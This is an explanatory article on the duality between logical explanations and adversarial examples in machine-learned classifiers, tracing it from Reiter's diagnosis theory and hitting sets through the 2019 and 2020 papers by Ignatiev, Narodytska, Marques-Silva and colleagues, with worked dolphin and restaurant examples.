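# The duality between explanations and adversarial examples (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019)

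## Explanations, adversarial examples and hitting sets before 2019

The duality between explanations and adversarial examples is a theorem about classifiers, machine-learned programs that sort inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved that the minimal reasons for a prediction and the minimal conditions that rule it out determine each other.

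The theorem connects research on interpretability and robustness, two fields that had developed mostly separately. Interpretability researchers want to know why a classifier gave a particular answer, while robustness researchers study how small a change to the input will alter that answer. By 2018 several groups suspected that the two questions were related, but their evidence was experimental. The theorem relies on mathematics older than either field in its present form, some of which comes from work on finding faulty components in electronic circuits.

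### Classifiers as functions

A classifier reads a fixed list of features. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take, and a choice of one value for every feature is an input (many papers say "instance"). If the domains are D₁ to Dₘ and K is the set of classes, the classifier is a function

κ : D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ → K

which assigns exactly one class to each input. How it arrives at the class does not matter here. A neural network is a function in this sense, and so is a list of four rules. For features with real-number values, Ignatiev and colleagues assume that someone has first cut the range into intervals.

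*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a survey of the field that grew out of this work, uses a toy classifier for recognising dolphins. The features are gills (yes or no), teeth (few or many), beak (yes or no) and length (3, 4 or 5), which makes 24 possible inputs. The classifier applies these rules in order: an animal with gills is not a dolphin; otherwise, an animal with many teeth is a dolphin; otherwise, an animal of length 4 is not a dolphin; any other animal is a dolphin.

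A literal is a statement that one feature has one particular value, such as "gills = no". A complete input is a set of literals, one per feature. A smaller set of literals covers every input that contains it. For example, {gills = no, length = 5} covers four inputs, because teeth and beak can each take two values. Two sets of literals break each other if they give some feature different values. For example, {gills = yes} breaks {gills = no, length = 5}, so no input can contain both.

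### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input close to a given one that receives a different prediction. Many authors also require the new prediction to be wrong, because the prediction should change if, for example, someone redraws a picture of a 5 until it is a 6. Common measures of distance are the sum of the changes to all features, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any single feature.

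Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem when they found that perturbations too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers fail. One of the simplest ways to produce such a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ H(y, ŷ))

Here H measures how far the model's output ŷ is from the correct label y. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that increases H, and the attack changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction.

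Attacks of this kind are heuristic, so they can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists. That is a serious gap for safety-critical uses, and by 2017 some researchers had turned to exact methods. Guy Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a system that translates a common type of neural network into a logical formula and determines whether any adversarial example exists within a chosen neighbourhood. A solver like this is an oracle, meaning that it answers yes-or-no questions about the model, and when an adversarial example exists it can usually supply one. Exact methods can be slow, however. Even deciding whether a neural network assigns a given class to any input at all is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in every case.

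### Explanations that carry a guarantee

LIME and SHAP, the best-known explanation methods, score each feature's importance to a prediction. LIME fits a simple model to sampled inputs, and SHAP approximates Shapley values, which divide credit by a rule from game theory. A logical explanation is instead a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Marques-Silva harshly criticizes methods without this guarantee, citing an explanation that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one.

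An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features of one input that guarantees its prediction when those features keep their values. For example, the toy classifier classifies an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5 as a dolphin. The features gills and length form an abductive explanation because all four inputs with no gills and length 5 are classified as dolphins. The set is minimal because the prediction changes if this animal has gills or if its length is 4.

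An oracle makes it simple to find one such explanation. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so features can be tested one at a time. The procedure starts with every feature fixed to its input value, then frees each feature in turn and uses the oracle to check whether the prediction can now change. If it can, the procedure fixes the feature again. After one oracle call per feature, the features still fixed form a minimal explanation, but it may not be the only one. For example, an animal with no gills, many teeth and length 5 has two abductive explanations, "no gills and many teeth" and "no gills and length 5". The order in which features are tested determines which one the procedure finds.

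The 2019 theorem uses a version with no reference input. An absolute explanation is a minimal set of literals that guarantees a given prediction for every input containing them. For the prediction "not a dolphin" there are two: {gills = yes} and {teeth = few, length = 4}. Its opposite number is the counterexample, a minimal set of literals that guarantees the prediction is some other class. The name is a little misleading, because a counterexample is usually not a complete input but a pattern that many inputs match. For "not a dolphin" the counterexamples are {gills = no, teeth = many}, {gills = no, length = 3} and {gills = no, length = 5}. (Marques-Silva's own table omits the last, but it follows from the same rules.)

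### Prime implicants and prime implicates

Logicians studied both notions long before anyone applied them to machine learning. Suppose an alarm rings when sensor a fires, or when sensors b and c fire together. The formula for this is "a or (b and c)".

An implicant is a set of literals that together force the formula to be true, and it is prime if every literal in it is needed. The alarm has two prime implicants, {a} and {b, c}. An implicate is an "or" statement that must hold whenever the formula is true. If the alarm is ringing, then a or b has fired, and also a or c has fired. Both statements are prime implicates, because neither remains an implicate if one of its alternatives is removed. Negating "a or b" gives a condition under which the alarm cannot ring, namely that neither a nor b fires.

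When the statement is "the classifier predicts this class" instead of "the alarm rings", an absolute explanation is a prime implicant of the statement, and a counterexample is the negation of one of its prime implicates.

### Hitting sets

Written as sets, the alarm's two prime implicates are {a, b} and {a, c}. A hitting set of this collection shares at least one element with every set in it, and is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of those sets. The set {a} is a minimal hitting set. So is {b, c}, because without b it would miss {a, b} and without c it would miss {a, c}. The set {a, b} also hits both sets, but it isn't minimal because {a} alone hits them. A minimal hitting set need not be the smallest one, since {b, c} is minimal but has twice as many elements as {a}.

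The minimal hitting sets of the implicates are therefore {a} and {b, c}, which are the prime implicants. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of {a} and {b, c} are {a, b} and {a, c}, the prime implicates. Marques-Silva traces the general result, for any formula of propositional logic, to a 1994 paper by Ron Rymon. The result holds because a formula is true exactly when all its prime implicates are true. Each implicate is a list of alternatives, so satisfying them all requires picking at least one alternative from every list. A minimal set of picks that does not contradict itself is a prime implicant.

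### Reiter's theory of diagnosis

The same pattern had already appeared in engineering. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, asked how to find a system's faulty parts using only a description of how the system should work and an observation that conflicts with that description.

Three inverters illustrate the idea. An inverter turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Inverter a receives the input 1 and feeds its output to both b and c. If all three work, a outputs 0 and the other two output 1. Suppose that b and c both output 0. Then a and b cannot both be working, and neither can a and c. Reiter calls each of these pairs a conflict, meaning a set of components that cannot all be working, given what someone has observed. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the observation if everything else worked. The two diagnoses here are {a} and {b,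 c}.

The conflicts are {a, b} and {a, c}, and the diagnoses are {a} and {b, c}. Reiter proved that the diagnoses of any system are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its conflicts. In outline, a diagnosis must hit every conflict because the components of a conflict it missed would all be assumed healthy, which is impossible. The diagnosis is also minimal, because moving any one of its components back among the healthy ones makes the assumptions contradictory, so the components assumed healthy then contain a conflict that the smaller set misses.

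Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should produce a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but it produces 1 and 0. The sum depends on two exclusive-or gates, X₁ and X₂, which form one minimal conflict. The wrong carry yields another, {X₁, A₂, O₁}, where A₂ is an and gate and O₁ an or gate. The remaining gate, A₁, is in neither conflict, because a working A₂ would have been enough to make the carry 1. The minimal hitting sets are {X₁}, {X₂, A₂} and {X₂, O₁}, so a failure in X₁ alone would explain both wrong outputs.

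Reiter also gave a procedure that avoids listing all the conflicts first. It builds candidate diagnoses step by step, and calls a theorem prover only to check whether some conflict shares no component with the current candidate. If so, the prover returns that conflict and the procedure extends the candidate. On the adder, this took five calls, and the prover had to return only the two minimal conflicts, not the larger sets that contain them. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that the procedure as Reiter described it could miss some diagnoses, and published a corrected version with a proof. The theorem is still valid, and *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) lists it as one of two important links between conflicts and diagnoses.

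Marques-Silva explains how to translate from circuits to classifiers. Each feature of an input becomes a component, and "this component is healthy" means "this feature keeps its value". The observation, which is false, is that the classifier predicted some other class. A minimal conflict is then a minimal set of features that cannot all keep their values while the prediction changes, which is an abductive explanation.

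### Two fields in 2018 and 2019

None of this was common knowledge among the people attacking and defending neural networks, where new defences kept failing. In slides for a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gave a "brief history" of defences published at leading conferences since 2016 and marked one after another "broken".

Some researchers hoped that interpretability would help. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, started from the fact that many attacks and many explanation methods use the same object, the gradient of the model with respect to its input. They trained image classifiers to minimise

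H(y, ŷ) + λ ‖∇ₓ H(y, ŷ)‖²

so that a network paid a penalty, with weight λ, for reacting strongly to small changes. On three sets of images of digits and letters, the resulting networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks much better than undefended ones did, though they still seemed vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at them.

The evidence on interpretability was weaker. Eleven people looked at altered digits and typed in the label they thought a reasonable classifier would choose. For handwritten digits, they chose the attacker's target 16.4% of the time when the attack was aimed at a penalised network and 2.0% when it was aimed at an ordinary one. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were closer, at 46.3% and 40.0%. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared how often people found the mistakes unreasonable, but the differences were not statistically significant at the usual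 threshold (p-values of 0.07 and 0.08). They offered only pictures to show whether the gradients themselves made better explanations, and said they could make no quantitative claim.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also found that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, made networks more robust but only slightly improved the look of their gradients. This suggests that the link between robustness and interpretability is not simple, but they still suspected that progress on either problem would likely be progress on both.

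Tomsett, Widdicombe and colleagues (2018) argued more broadly in *Why the Failure?* that the two problems "are conceptually linked" and that insight into one can give insight into the other. They were writing about military uses, where commanders must be able to justify decisions and enemies have strong reasons to tamper with inputs. They supported their argument with examples from the literature and some experiments of their own. According to Ignatiev and colleagues' summary, one such insight is that adversarial and ordinary inputs produce different patterns of activity inside a network. This does not establish which explanation goes with which adversarial example, or whether a link must exist for every classifier. In a keynote at the AAAI conference in 2019, Goodfellow conjectured that there should be a connection between adversarial attacks and explanations, and pointed out that nobody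 had yet found it.

Meanwhile, a few researchers had begun to compute explanations with logic. In 2018, Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche showed how to compile certain classifiers into a logical structure from which one can read off every explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues note, however, that this structure can be exponentially large.

Narodytska had worked on both verification and explanation. At AAAI in 2018, she and four co-authors presented a method for verifying properties of binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be +1 or −1. At AAAI in 2019, she, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva presented a way to extract explanations on demand as prime implicants. This scaled better than compilation, and the duality paper builds on its ideas.

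## What the 2019 paper proved and tested

Ignatiev and colleagues state the duality theorem for a class as a whole, with no reference input. Let κ be the classifier and c a class. A set of literals E guarantees c if

E ⊆ x implies κ(x) = c, for every input x

and a set of literals C rules c out if

C ⊆ x implies κ(x) ≠ c, for every input x.

An absolute explanation of c is a minimal set that guarantees c, and a counterexample to c is a minimal set that rules c out.

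### Theorem 1

The main theorem is that every explanation of a class and every counterexample to that class break each other, meaning they give different values to at least one feature.

To prove this, suppose that an explanation E and a counterexample C do not disagree on any feature. Then we can construct an input that contains both by using the values that E and C specify and choosing any values for the remaining features. The classifier must assign c to this input because it contains E, and must assign some other class because it contains C. But a classifier assigns exactly one class to each input, so E and C must disagree on at least one feature.

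Ignatiev and colleagues use a chain of logical formulas to prove that no input can match both sets. Showing that the sets disagree on a feature also requires the construction above, which works only if every combination of feature values counts as an input.

### The converse

Theorem 1 alone does not show that explanations and counterexamples determine each other. We also need to know that any set that breaks every explanation rules out the class. Ignatiev and colleagues call it "straightforward" to compute explanations from counterexamples and vice versa, and leave out the short argument.

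Suppose that S breaks every explanation of c, but that some input containing S is still assigned c. The literals of that input together guarantee c, because no other input contains them all. Removing literals one at a time, until removing any other would lose the guarantee, leaves an explanation. S breaks this explanation, so the two give some feature different values. This is impossible, because both are part of the same input, which has only one value for each feature. So no input containing S is assigned c.

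A set therefore breaks every explanation for class c exactly when it rules c out, and the minimal sets that do so are the counterexamples. Swapping "c" and "some other class" in the same argument shows that the minimal sets that break every counterexample are the explanations.

Hitting sets are relevant because a set of literals breaks an explanation by containing at least one literal that contradicts it. In the dolphin example, the literals that contradict {teeth = few, length = 4} are "teeth = many", "length = 3" and "length = 5". If one makes such a list for every explanation, the counterexamples are the minimal hitting sets of the lists. Ignatiev and colleagues call this a generalized duality. Reiter's components are either healthy or faulty, but a feature can have many values, and one must discard any hitting set that gives a feature two values.

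The lists have to be complete. In the survey, Marques-Silva states only that explanations and counterexamples break each other. A table there omits the counterexample {gills = no, length = 5} but still meets this condition, because the two counterexamples it lists break both explanations. However, computing explanations from those two counterexamples gives {teeth = few, length = 5} as a reason for "not a dolphin", which is wrong because an animal with few teeth, length 5 and no gills is classified as a dolphin.

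### Three or more classes

The published definition of a counterexample is ambiguous when there are more than two classes. Read literally, it requires the set to guarantee one particular class other than c. The proof only requires the set to guarantee that the prediction is not c, and Marques-Silva's later definition matches the proof.

The difference matters for the converse. Suppose a classifier predicts "red" if a is true. If a is false, it predicts "green" when b is true and "blue" when b is false. The only explanation of "red" is {a}, and the only minimal set that breaks it is {not a}. {not a} rules out "red" but does not determine which other class results. Under the literal reading, the counterexamples would be {not a, b} and {not a, not b}, and nobody could recover them from {a}, which does not contain b. If a counterexample only has to guarantee "some other class", the single counterexample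 is {not a}, as the converse requires.

### The restaurant example

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a textbook problem by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a program predicts whether a customer will wait for a table. *Rigorous Verification and Explanation of ML Models*, a 2020 tutorial by Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues, reproduces the data on a slide. The data consist of twelve visits with ten features each. An off-the-shelf tool produced five rules that fit all twelve visits and use only four of the features.

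Some of these features have more than two values, but the rules only need four true-or-false tests:

- p: the restaurant has some patrons, so it is neither empty nor full
- e: the estimated wait is over 60 minutes
- w: it is the weekend
- r: the restaurant is in the most expensive category

The prediction is Yes when e is false and either p is true, or w is true and r is false. The prediction Yes has two explanations, {p, not e} and {w, not r, not e}, and three counterexamples, {e}, {not p, not w} and {not p, r}.

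Each explanation breaks each counterexample. The counterexample {e} contradicts "not e", which is in both explanations. {not p, not w} contradicts p in one explanation and w in the other, and {not p, r} contradicts p in one and "not r" in the other.

The counterexamples also follow from the explanations alone. The literals that contradict {p, not e} are "not p" and e, and those that contradict {w, not r, not e} are "not w", r and e. Since e is in both lists, it is a counterexample by itself. Without e, a counterexample needs "not p" from the first list and either "not w" or r from the second, which gives the other two.

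### Computing the explanations

For a neural network, neither list is available at the start. Algorithm 1 in the paper builds them together, using an oracle that can check whether a set of literals guarantees a class. It repeats these steps:

1. Find a smallest set of literals that breaks every counterexample found so far and does not contain an explanation already found. This set is the candidate. If there is none, stop.
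2. Use the oracle to check whether the candidate guarantees the class. If it does, save it as an explanation.
3. If it does not, the oracle supplies an input that contains the candidate but receives another class. Remove literals from this input one at a time, keeping only those needed to guarantee that other class, and save the result as a counterexample.

On the restaurant example, one run goes as follows.

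| Candidate | Guarantees Yes? | Input from the oracle | What the algorithm saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} | No | {p, e, w, not r} | Counterexample {e} |
| {not e} | No | {not p, not e, not w, not r} | Counterexample {not p, not w} |
| {not e, w} | No | {not p, not e, w, r} | Counterexample {not p, r} |
| {not e, p} | Yes | | Explanation {not e, p} |
| {not e, w, not r} | Yes | | Explanation {not e, w, not r} |

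After the fifth candidate, every set that breaks all three counterexamples contains one of the two explanations, so the algorithm stops.

The algorithm works because, by Theorem 1, any set that guarantees the class must break every counterexample, including those found so far. If a successful candidate had a smaller subset that also guaranteed the class, the algorithm would have chosen that subset first, so every set it saves is minimal. It also finds every explanation, because any not yet found is still available as a candidate. Each failed candidate produces a new counterexample, because the candidate breaks all the old ones but not the one inside the input the oracle supplied.

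Step 3 follows the definition literally and targets one particular other class. With three or more classes, this can make the counterexamples longer than necessary, but the algorithm still finds every explanation.

The algorithm always finds all the explanations, but it may stop before finding all the counterexamples. A version with the roles of the two exchanged will find them all.

### Theorem 2

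Theorem 2 shows how to turn a counterexample into an adversarial example. The method takes the counterexample nearest to a given input and sets every feature that the counterexample leaves open to that feature's value in the input. The result is the nearest input with a different prediction.

The proof has two steps. First, every input with a different prediction contains a counterexample, because one can remove literals from the input until a minimal set remains. Second, among the inputs that contain a given counterexample, the nearest keeps the original values of all other features, since under the usual distance measures an unnecessary change never brings an input closer to the original. The nearest of these inputs across all counterexamples is therefore the nearest input with a different prediction.

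For example, a weekend visit to a cheap restaurant with some patrons and a short wait is {p, not e, w, not r}. If distance is the number of tests that change, the counterexample {e} is one change away and the other two are two changes away. Copying the visit's other values into {e} gives {p, e, w, not r}, the same visit with a wait of over an hour, for which the prediction is No.

Counterexamples and adversarial examples do not always correspond one to one. The first visit in the data is {p, not e, not w, r}, and all three counterexamples are one change away from it. For two of them, {not p, not w} and {not p, r}, that change gives the same new input, {not p, not e, not w, r}.

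Ignatiev and colleagues also define "adversarial example" broadly, as the closest input with a different prediction, even if that prediction is correct or the input is far away. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) calls such an input a counterfactual and reserves "adversarial example" for inputs that the model misclassifies. By his definitions, a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Theorem 2 is also about counterfactuals in his sense, and identifying which of them are errors requires separate knowledge of the right answer. In the restaurant example, declining to wait for over an hour is probably not an error.

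### The cost

Every oracle call in Algorithm 1 is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), and so is finding a smallest candidate. The algorithm can also need an enormous number of calls. With n true-or-false features there are 3ⁿ sets of literals, because each feature can be true, false or absent. According to *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (2014), the maximum number of prime implicants, which are the explanations here, is between the order of 3ⁿ/n and 3ⁿ/√n. This maximum grows faster than 2ⁿ, the number of inputs.

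Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is exponential, but add that in some settings it does not often occur in practice. Even so, Theorem 2 is an indirect way to find one adversarial example. It requires the nearest counterexample, which the proof finds by first computing all the counterexamples. A verifier such as Reluplex can search a neighbourhood of the input directly.

### The test on handwritten digits

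The paper's one experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Ignatiev and colleagues chose the digits 5 and 6 because they look alike, and trained neural networks to tell them apart. They translated the networks into linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and used the commercial solver CPLEX as the oracle. They ran the whole experiment on a laptop.

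Ignatiev and colleagues simplified the problem in two ways because there were too many explanations and counterexamples otherwise. They made every pixel either black or white, and they let only the pixels in a small patch change, keeping the rest as they were in one particular image. The patch had 20 pixels for the image of a 5 and 7 pixels for the image of a 6. They picked areas that were likely to distinguish the two digits. Ignatiev points out in *XPCE-duality Experiment*, the instructions for the published code, that if a patch is too small, the prediction stays the same whatever colours its pixels have, so there are no explanations or counterexamples.

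For the 5, the algorithm found 20 explanations, each consisting of one black pixel. If at least one of these pixels was black, the network predicted 5. The only counterexample made all 20 white, and the network classified the resulting image as a 6. For the 6, the algorithm found seven explanations, each consisting of one white pixel. The only counterexample made all seven black, which changed the prediction to 5.

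The theorem requires this pattern. A set that breaks 20 one-pixel explanations has to reverse all 20 pixels, so there can be only one counterexample. The code finds the counterexamples in a separate run, by computing explanations of the opposite digit, so their agreement with the theorem also checks the program.

This is a very simple case, however. With the rest of the image fixed, the network predicts 5 unless all 20 pixels in the larger patch are white. Only one of that patch's 1,048,576 possible colourings therefore changes the prediction, and the same is true of only one of the smaller patch's 128. A program could check every colouring of both patches without using the theorem. A full black-and-white image of this kind has 784 pixels and about 10²³⁶ colourings, and the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm would perform at that size. Ignatiev and colleagues report no running times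 even for the patches.

The explanations are also absolute only within the patch. A single black pixel guarantees that the network answers 5 only if the pixels outside the patch stay as they are in this particular image of a 5. Ignatiev and colleagues did not test whether a person would still see a 5 in the altered image or would no longer see one, in which case the network would be right to change its answer.

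### The reviews

The three NeurIPS reviewers of Ignatiev and colleagues' paper liked the theory but had doubts about its use. One praised the novelty but objected that the computation could grow with the number of possible inputs, which is "intractably large even for the simplest problems". Another, not an expert in logic, wrote that the paper was missing a "so what" and that experiments had already shown its main point. They found the digit example "toyish" and would have preferred data with fewer features. The third thought the digit example made the theory much easier to grasp and considered the paper important but dense.

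Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva replied that the solvers their method depends on were improving quickly, and that understanding the link would lead to better exact methods and better heuristics. They also cited Goodfellow's conjecture as evidence that the question mattered. They said they chose images because colours can show how each explanation contradicts each counterexample.

The reply persuaded the reviewer who had asked "so what" to support acceptance. It is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but its only answer to the objection about size is an expectation that solvers will improve. At a tutorial in February 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues presented the two theorems as "preliminary results" and put "Scalability, scalability, scalability" first on their closing list of challenges.

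## Contrastive explanations and the duality for a single prediction, 2020 to 2023

The 2019 theorem describes a class as a whole, but someone who has been refused a loan usually wants to know about one decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva took up that case with Nicholas Asher in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (2020), which proved a duality between two kinds of explanation for a single prediction. (Another version of the paper is titled *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*.) An abductive explanation answers "why this prediction?", and a contrastive explanation answers "why not some other prediction?"

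### The two definitions

Let v be the input and c the class that the classifier κ assigns to it. A set of features X guarantees the prediction if

xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X implies κ(x) = c, for every input x

and a set of features Y can change the prediction if

xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y, and κ(x) ≠ c, for some input x.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values change. Both are sets of features rather than literals because the input already supplies the values.

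In the restaurant example, a weekday visit to an expensive restaurant with some patrons and a short wait makes p and r true and e and w false. The only abductive explanation is {p, e}, because those two values together guarantee a Yes and neither does so alone. The contrastive explanations are {p} and {e}, because changing either feature turns the answer to No, while changing w and r has no effect.

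### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that the abductive explanations of a prediction are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. In the example, {p, e} is the only minimal set that hits both {p} and {e}.

Ignatiev and colleagues derive this from a general fact about contradictions. Suppose a list of statements is contradictory, and some of the statements are optional, meaning we may give them up, while the rest are compulsory. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a minimal set of optional statements that contradicts the compulsory ones. A minimal correction subset is a minimal set of optional statements whose removal makes the remaining statements consistent.

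Here the compulsory statement is "the classifier predicts some class other than c", and the optional statements are the literals of the input. The minimal unsatisfiable subsets are the abductive explanations, and the minimal correction subsets are the contrastive ones. The two kinds of subset correspond to Reiter's conflicts and diagnoses respectively, so his theorem completes the proof.

The duality also has a short direct proof. If a set of features X misses some contrastive explanation, changing the features in that explanation can change the prediction while everything in X stays fixed, so X does not guarantee the prediction. Conversely, if X does not guarantee the prediction, changing the features outside X can change it. Those features include a contrastive explanation, which X misses. So X guarantees the prediction exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, and the minimal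 sets that do so are the abductive explanations. The same argument, with the two kinds of explanation exchanged, proves the other half of the theorem.

### From counterexamples to contrastive explanations

Ignatiev and colleagues point out "crucial differences" from the 2019 theorem, which has no reference input. A counterexample specifies feature values, whereas a contrastive explanation only lists features that can be changed to alter the prediction. For example, the toy classifier recognises an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5 as a dolphin, and {length} is a contrastive explanation. The explanation does not specify that length 4 changes the prediction but length 3 does not.

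Contrastive explanations can nevertheless be derived from counterexamples. Each counterexample differs from the input on some set of features, and the minimal sets among these are the contrastive explanations.

To see why, suppose we change the input to match a counterexample. The new input contains the counterexample, so it has a different class, and the listed features can therefore change the prediction. Conversely, suppose that changing the features in Y produces an input with a different class. That input contains a counterexample, which can differ from the original input only on features in Y, so Y includes one of the lists.

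The restaurant's counterexamples are {e}, {not p, not w} and {not p, r}. The weekday visit differs from them on {e}, {p} and {p} respectively, which gives the two contrastive explanations above. If the same visit takes place at the weekend, it differs from them on {e}, {p, w} and {p}. The set {p, w} is not minimal because it contains {p}, so the contrastive explanations are again {e} and {p}.

A literal of the input contradicts a counterexample exactly when the two differ on that literal's feature, so an abductive explanation "breaks" a counterexample exactly when it "hits" its list of differing features. The 2020 theorem therefore follows from the 2019 theorem and its converse. The reverse derivation is impossible from one prediction alone, because one cannot tell from {p} and {e} that the classifier ever uses w or r.

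The smallest contrastive explanation is the most useful one for robustness, since it gives the fewest features whose change alters the prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues note that this number is the input's robustness when distance is measured by how many features change.

### Listing every explanation

The theorem also provides a way to find all the explanations of a prediction. The algorithm works like the one from 2019, except that each candidate is a set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation found so far. If fixing those features doesn't guarantee the prediction, the remaining features can change it, and the algorithm reduces them to a new contrastive explanation.

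Contrastive explanations are easier to compute than abductive ones. Finding one can take a number of oracle calls that grows only logarithmically with the number of features, while the known methods for finding one abductive explanation need a linear number in the worst case. Some methods also list contrastive explanations directly, but Ignatiev and colleagues knew of none that lists abductive explanations without also computing contrastive ones.

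They tested the algorithm on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. Each model had 50 trees per class, and each tree applied at most three tests to an input. The six datasets covered income, loans, reoffending (two datasets), credit risk and spam. The algorithm found every explanation for all 17,811 inputs, about 201,000 abductive and 248,000 contrastive explanations in total. The table gives averages.

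| Dataset | Abductive explanations per input | Features in each | Contrastive explanations per input | Features in each | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Lending | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| German (credit) | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 16.9 |
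| Spambase | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

On every dataset, abductive explanations were fewer but larger than contrastive ones. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that people may prefer contrastive explanations because they are shorter, but did not test this on people.

This is much stronger evidence of practicality than the digit patches of 2019, but the models were still modest. For the spam data, Ignatiev and colleagues kept only the ten most influential words to make the problem manageable. They also say the average time ranged from a fraction of a second to "a couple of seconds", which understates it for the German data, where one input took 193 seconds and one, possibly the same one, needed 7,829 oracle calls.

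### The comparison with SHAP

Two further experiments used whole images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels in 16 shades of grey. The program listed up to 2,000 contrastive explanations per image, smallest first, and Ignatiev and colleagues compared them with the pixels that SHAP scored as most important.

In one experiment, boosted trees classified images of digits as real or generated by a neural network. For each of 100 random images, Ignatiev and colleagues collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 per image on average, and compared them with the same number of top pixels from SHAP. The two sets overlapped by 40%. When the trees classified digits as 3s or 5s, the sets averaged 38 pixels and overlapped by 60%.

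If both methods chose pixels at random from the whole image, the expected overlaps would be about 8% and 5%. These baselines are slightly too low, because neither method should pick a pixel that the model never uses. The trees for 3s and 5s together contain at most 350 questions, so they use fewer than half of the pixels. The overlap is still well above chance, but it does not show that SHAP's scores carry any guarantee.

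I find the individual pictures more informative than the overlap.

For a real 6, many of the smallest contrastive explanations were single pixels at the edge of the image. The fakes often had a few grey pixels there and real digits rarely did, so the classifier had learned to rely on this defect. Changing one such pixel was enough to make it classify a real digit as fake, which means that each of these explanations also identifies a robustness failure.

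### What else the duality made possible

Some uses of the theorem do not require a full list of explanations. For example, if a contrastive explanation has only one feature, that feature is in every abductive explanation, because each abductive explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation.

It follows, as Marques-Silva also states, that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. Removing a feature from an abductive explanation leaves a set that shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, so that contrastive explanation must contain the removed feature. The same argument works in the other direction. One can therefore check whether a classifier's decision depended on, say, an applicant's sex by searching whichever kind of explanation is easier to compute.

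*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all contrastive explanations of a decision tree's prediction in polynomial time when the features are true-or-false. Each path to a different class gives a list of the features on which the input departs from that path, and the minimal lists are the contrastive explanations. In a summary of their work, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues report that the duality also helped to prove that checking whether a feature belongs to some explanation of a decision tree's prediction takes polynomial time.

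The duality also gives a way to find the smallest abductive explanation. The Yes prediction for a weekend visit to a cheap restaurant with some patrons and a short wait has the contrastive explanations {e}, {p, w} and {p, r}. Their minimal hitting sets are {p, e} and {e, w, r}, so {p, e} is the smallest abductive explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses this approach for neural networks that repeatedly respond to their surroundings. Modern solvers can often find a smallest hitting set faster than they can find a smallest explanation directly. Even an incomplete list of contrastive explanations gives a lower bound, because the smallest set that hits all of them cannot be larger than the smallest abductive explanation.

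### Impossible inputs

The definitions so far treat every combination of feature values as possible, including a husband who is not married. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) adds constraints that exclude such combinations and proves that the duality still holds. It holds because the direct proof above works for any set of permitted inputs that includes the one being explained. Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper, however, can fail when some combinations are excluded.

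One of their examples is a classifier that predicts high earnings for anyone who is married. Among everyone else, it predicts low earnings for men whose family relationship is not "husband" and high earnings for the rest. It therefore predicts low earnings for a separated man listed as "not in family". Without constraints, the only abductive explanation is {status, relationship, sex}, and each of these features is a contrastive explanation by itself.

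Now suppose that every man listed as "not in family" is separated and every husband is married. Changing only this man's status, or only his relationship, can no longer produce a permitted input with high earnings. The contrastive explanations become {sex} and {status, relationship}, and the abductive ones become {sex, status} and {sex, relationship}. (Yu and colleagues apply only the first constraint in this example, but {status, relationship} is not minimal without the second.)

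In general, constraints allow smaller abductive explanations, while each contrastive explanation found under the constraints contains one that was valid without them. For boosted trees on the Adult data, the smallest abductive explanation fell from an average of 5.02 features to 2.84, and the smallest contrastive explanation rose from 1.10 to 2.13. This suggests that some apparent one-feature weaknesses depend on combinations of features that no real person could have. But the constraints came from patterns in the training data and were on average about 99% accurate on new data, so a guarantee that depends on them does not hold where they are wrong.

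### Ranges of values

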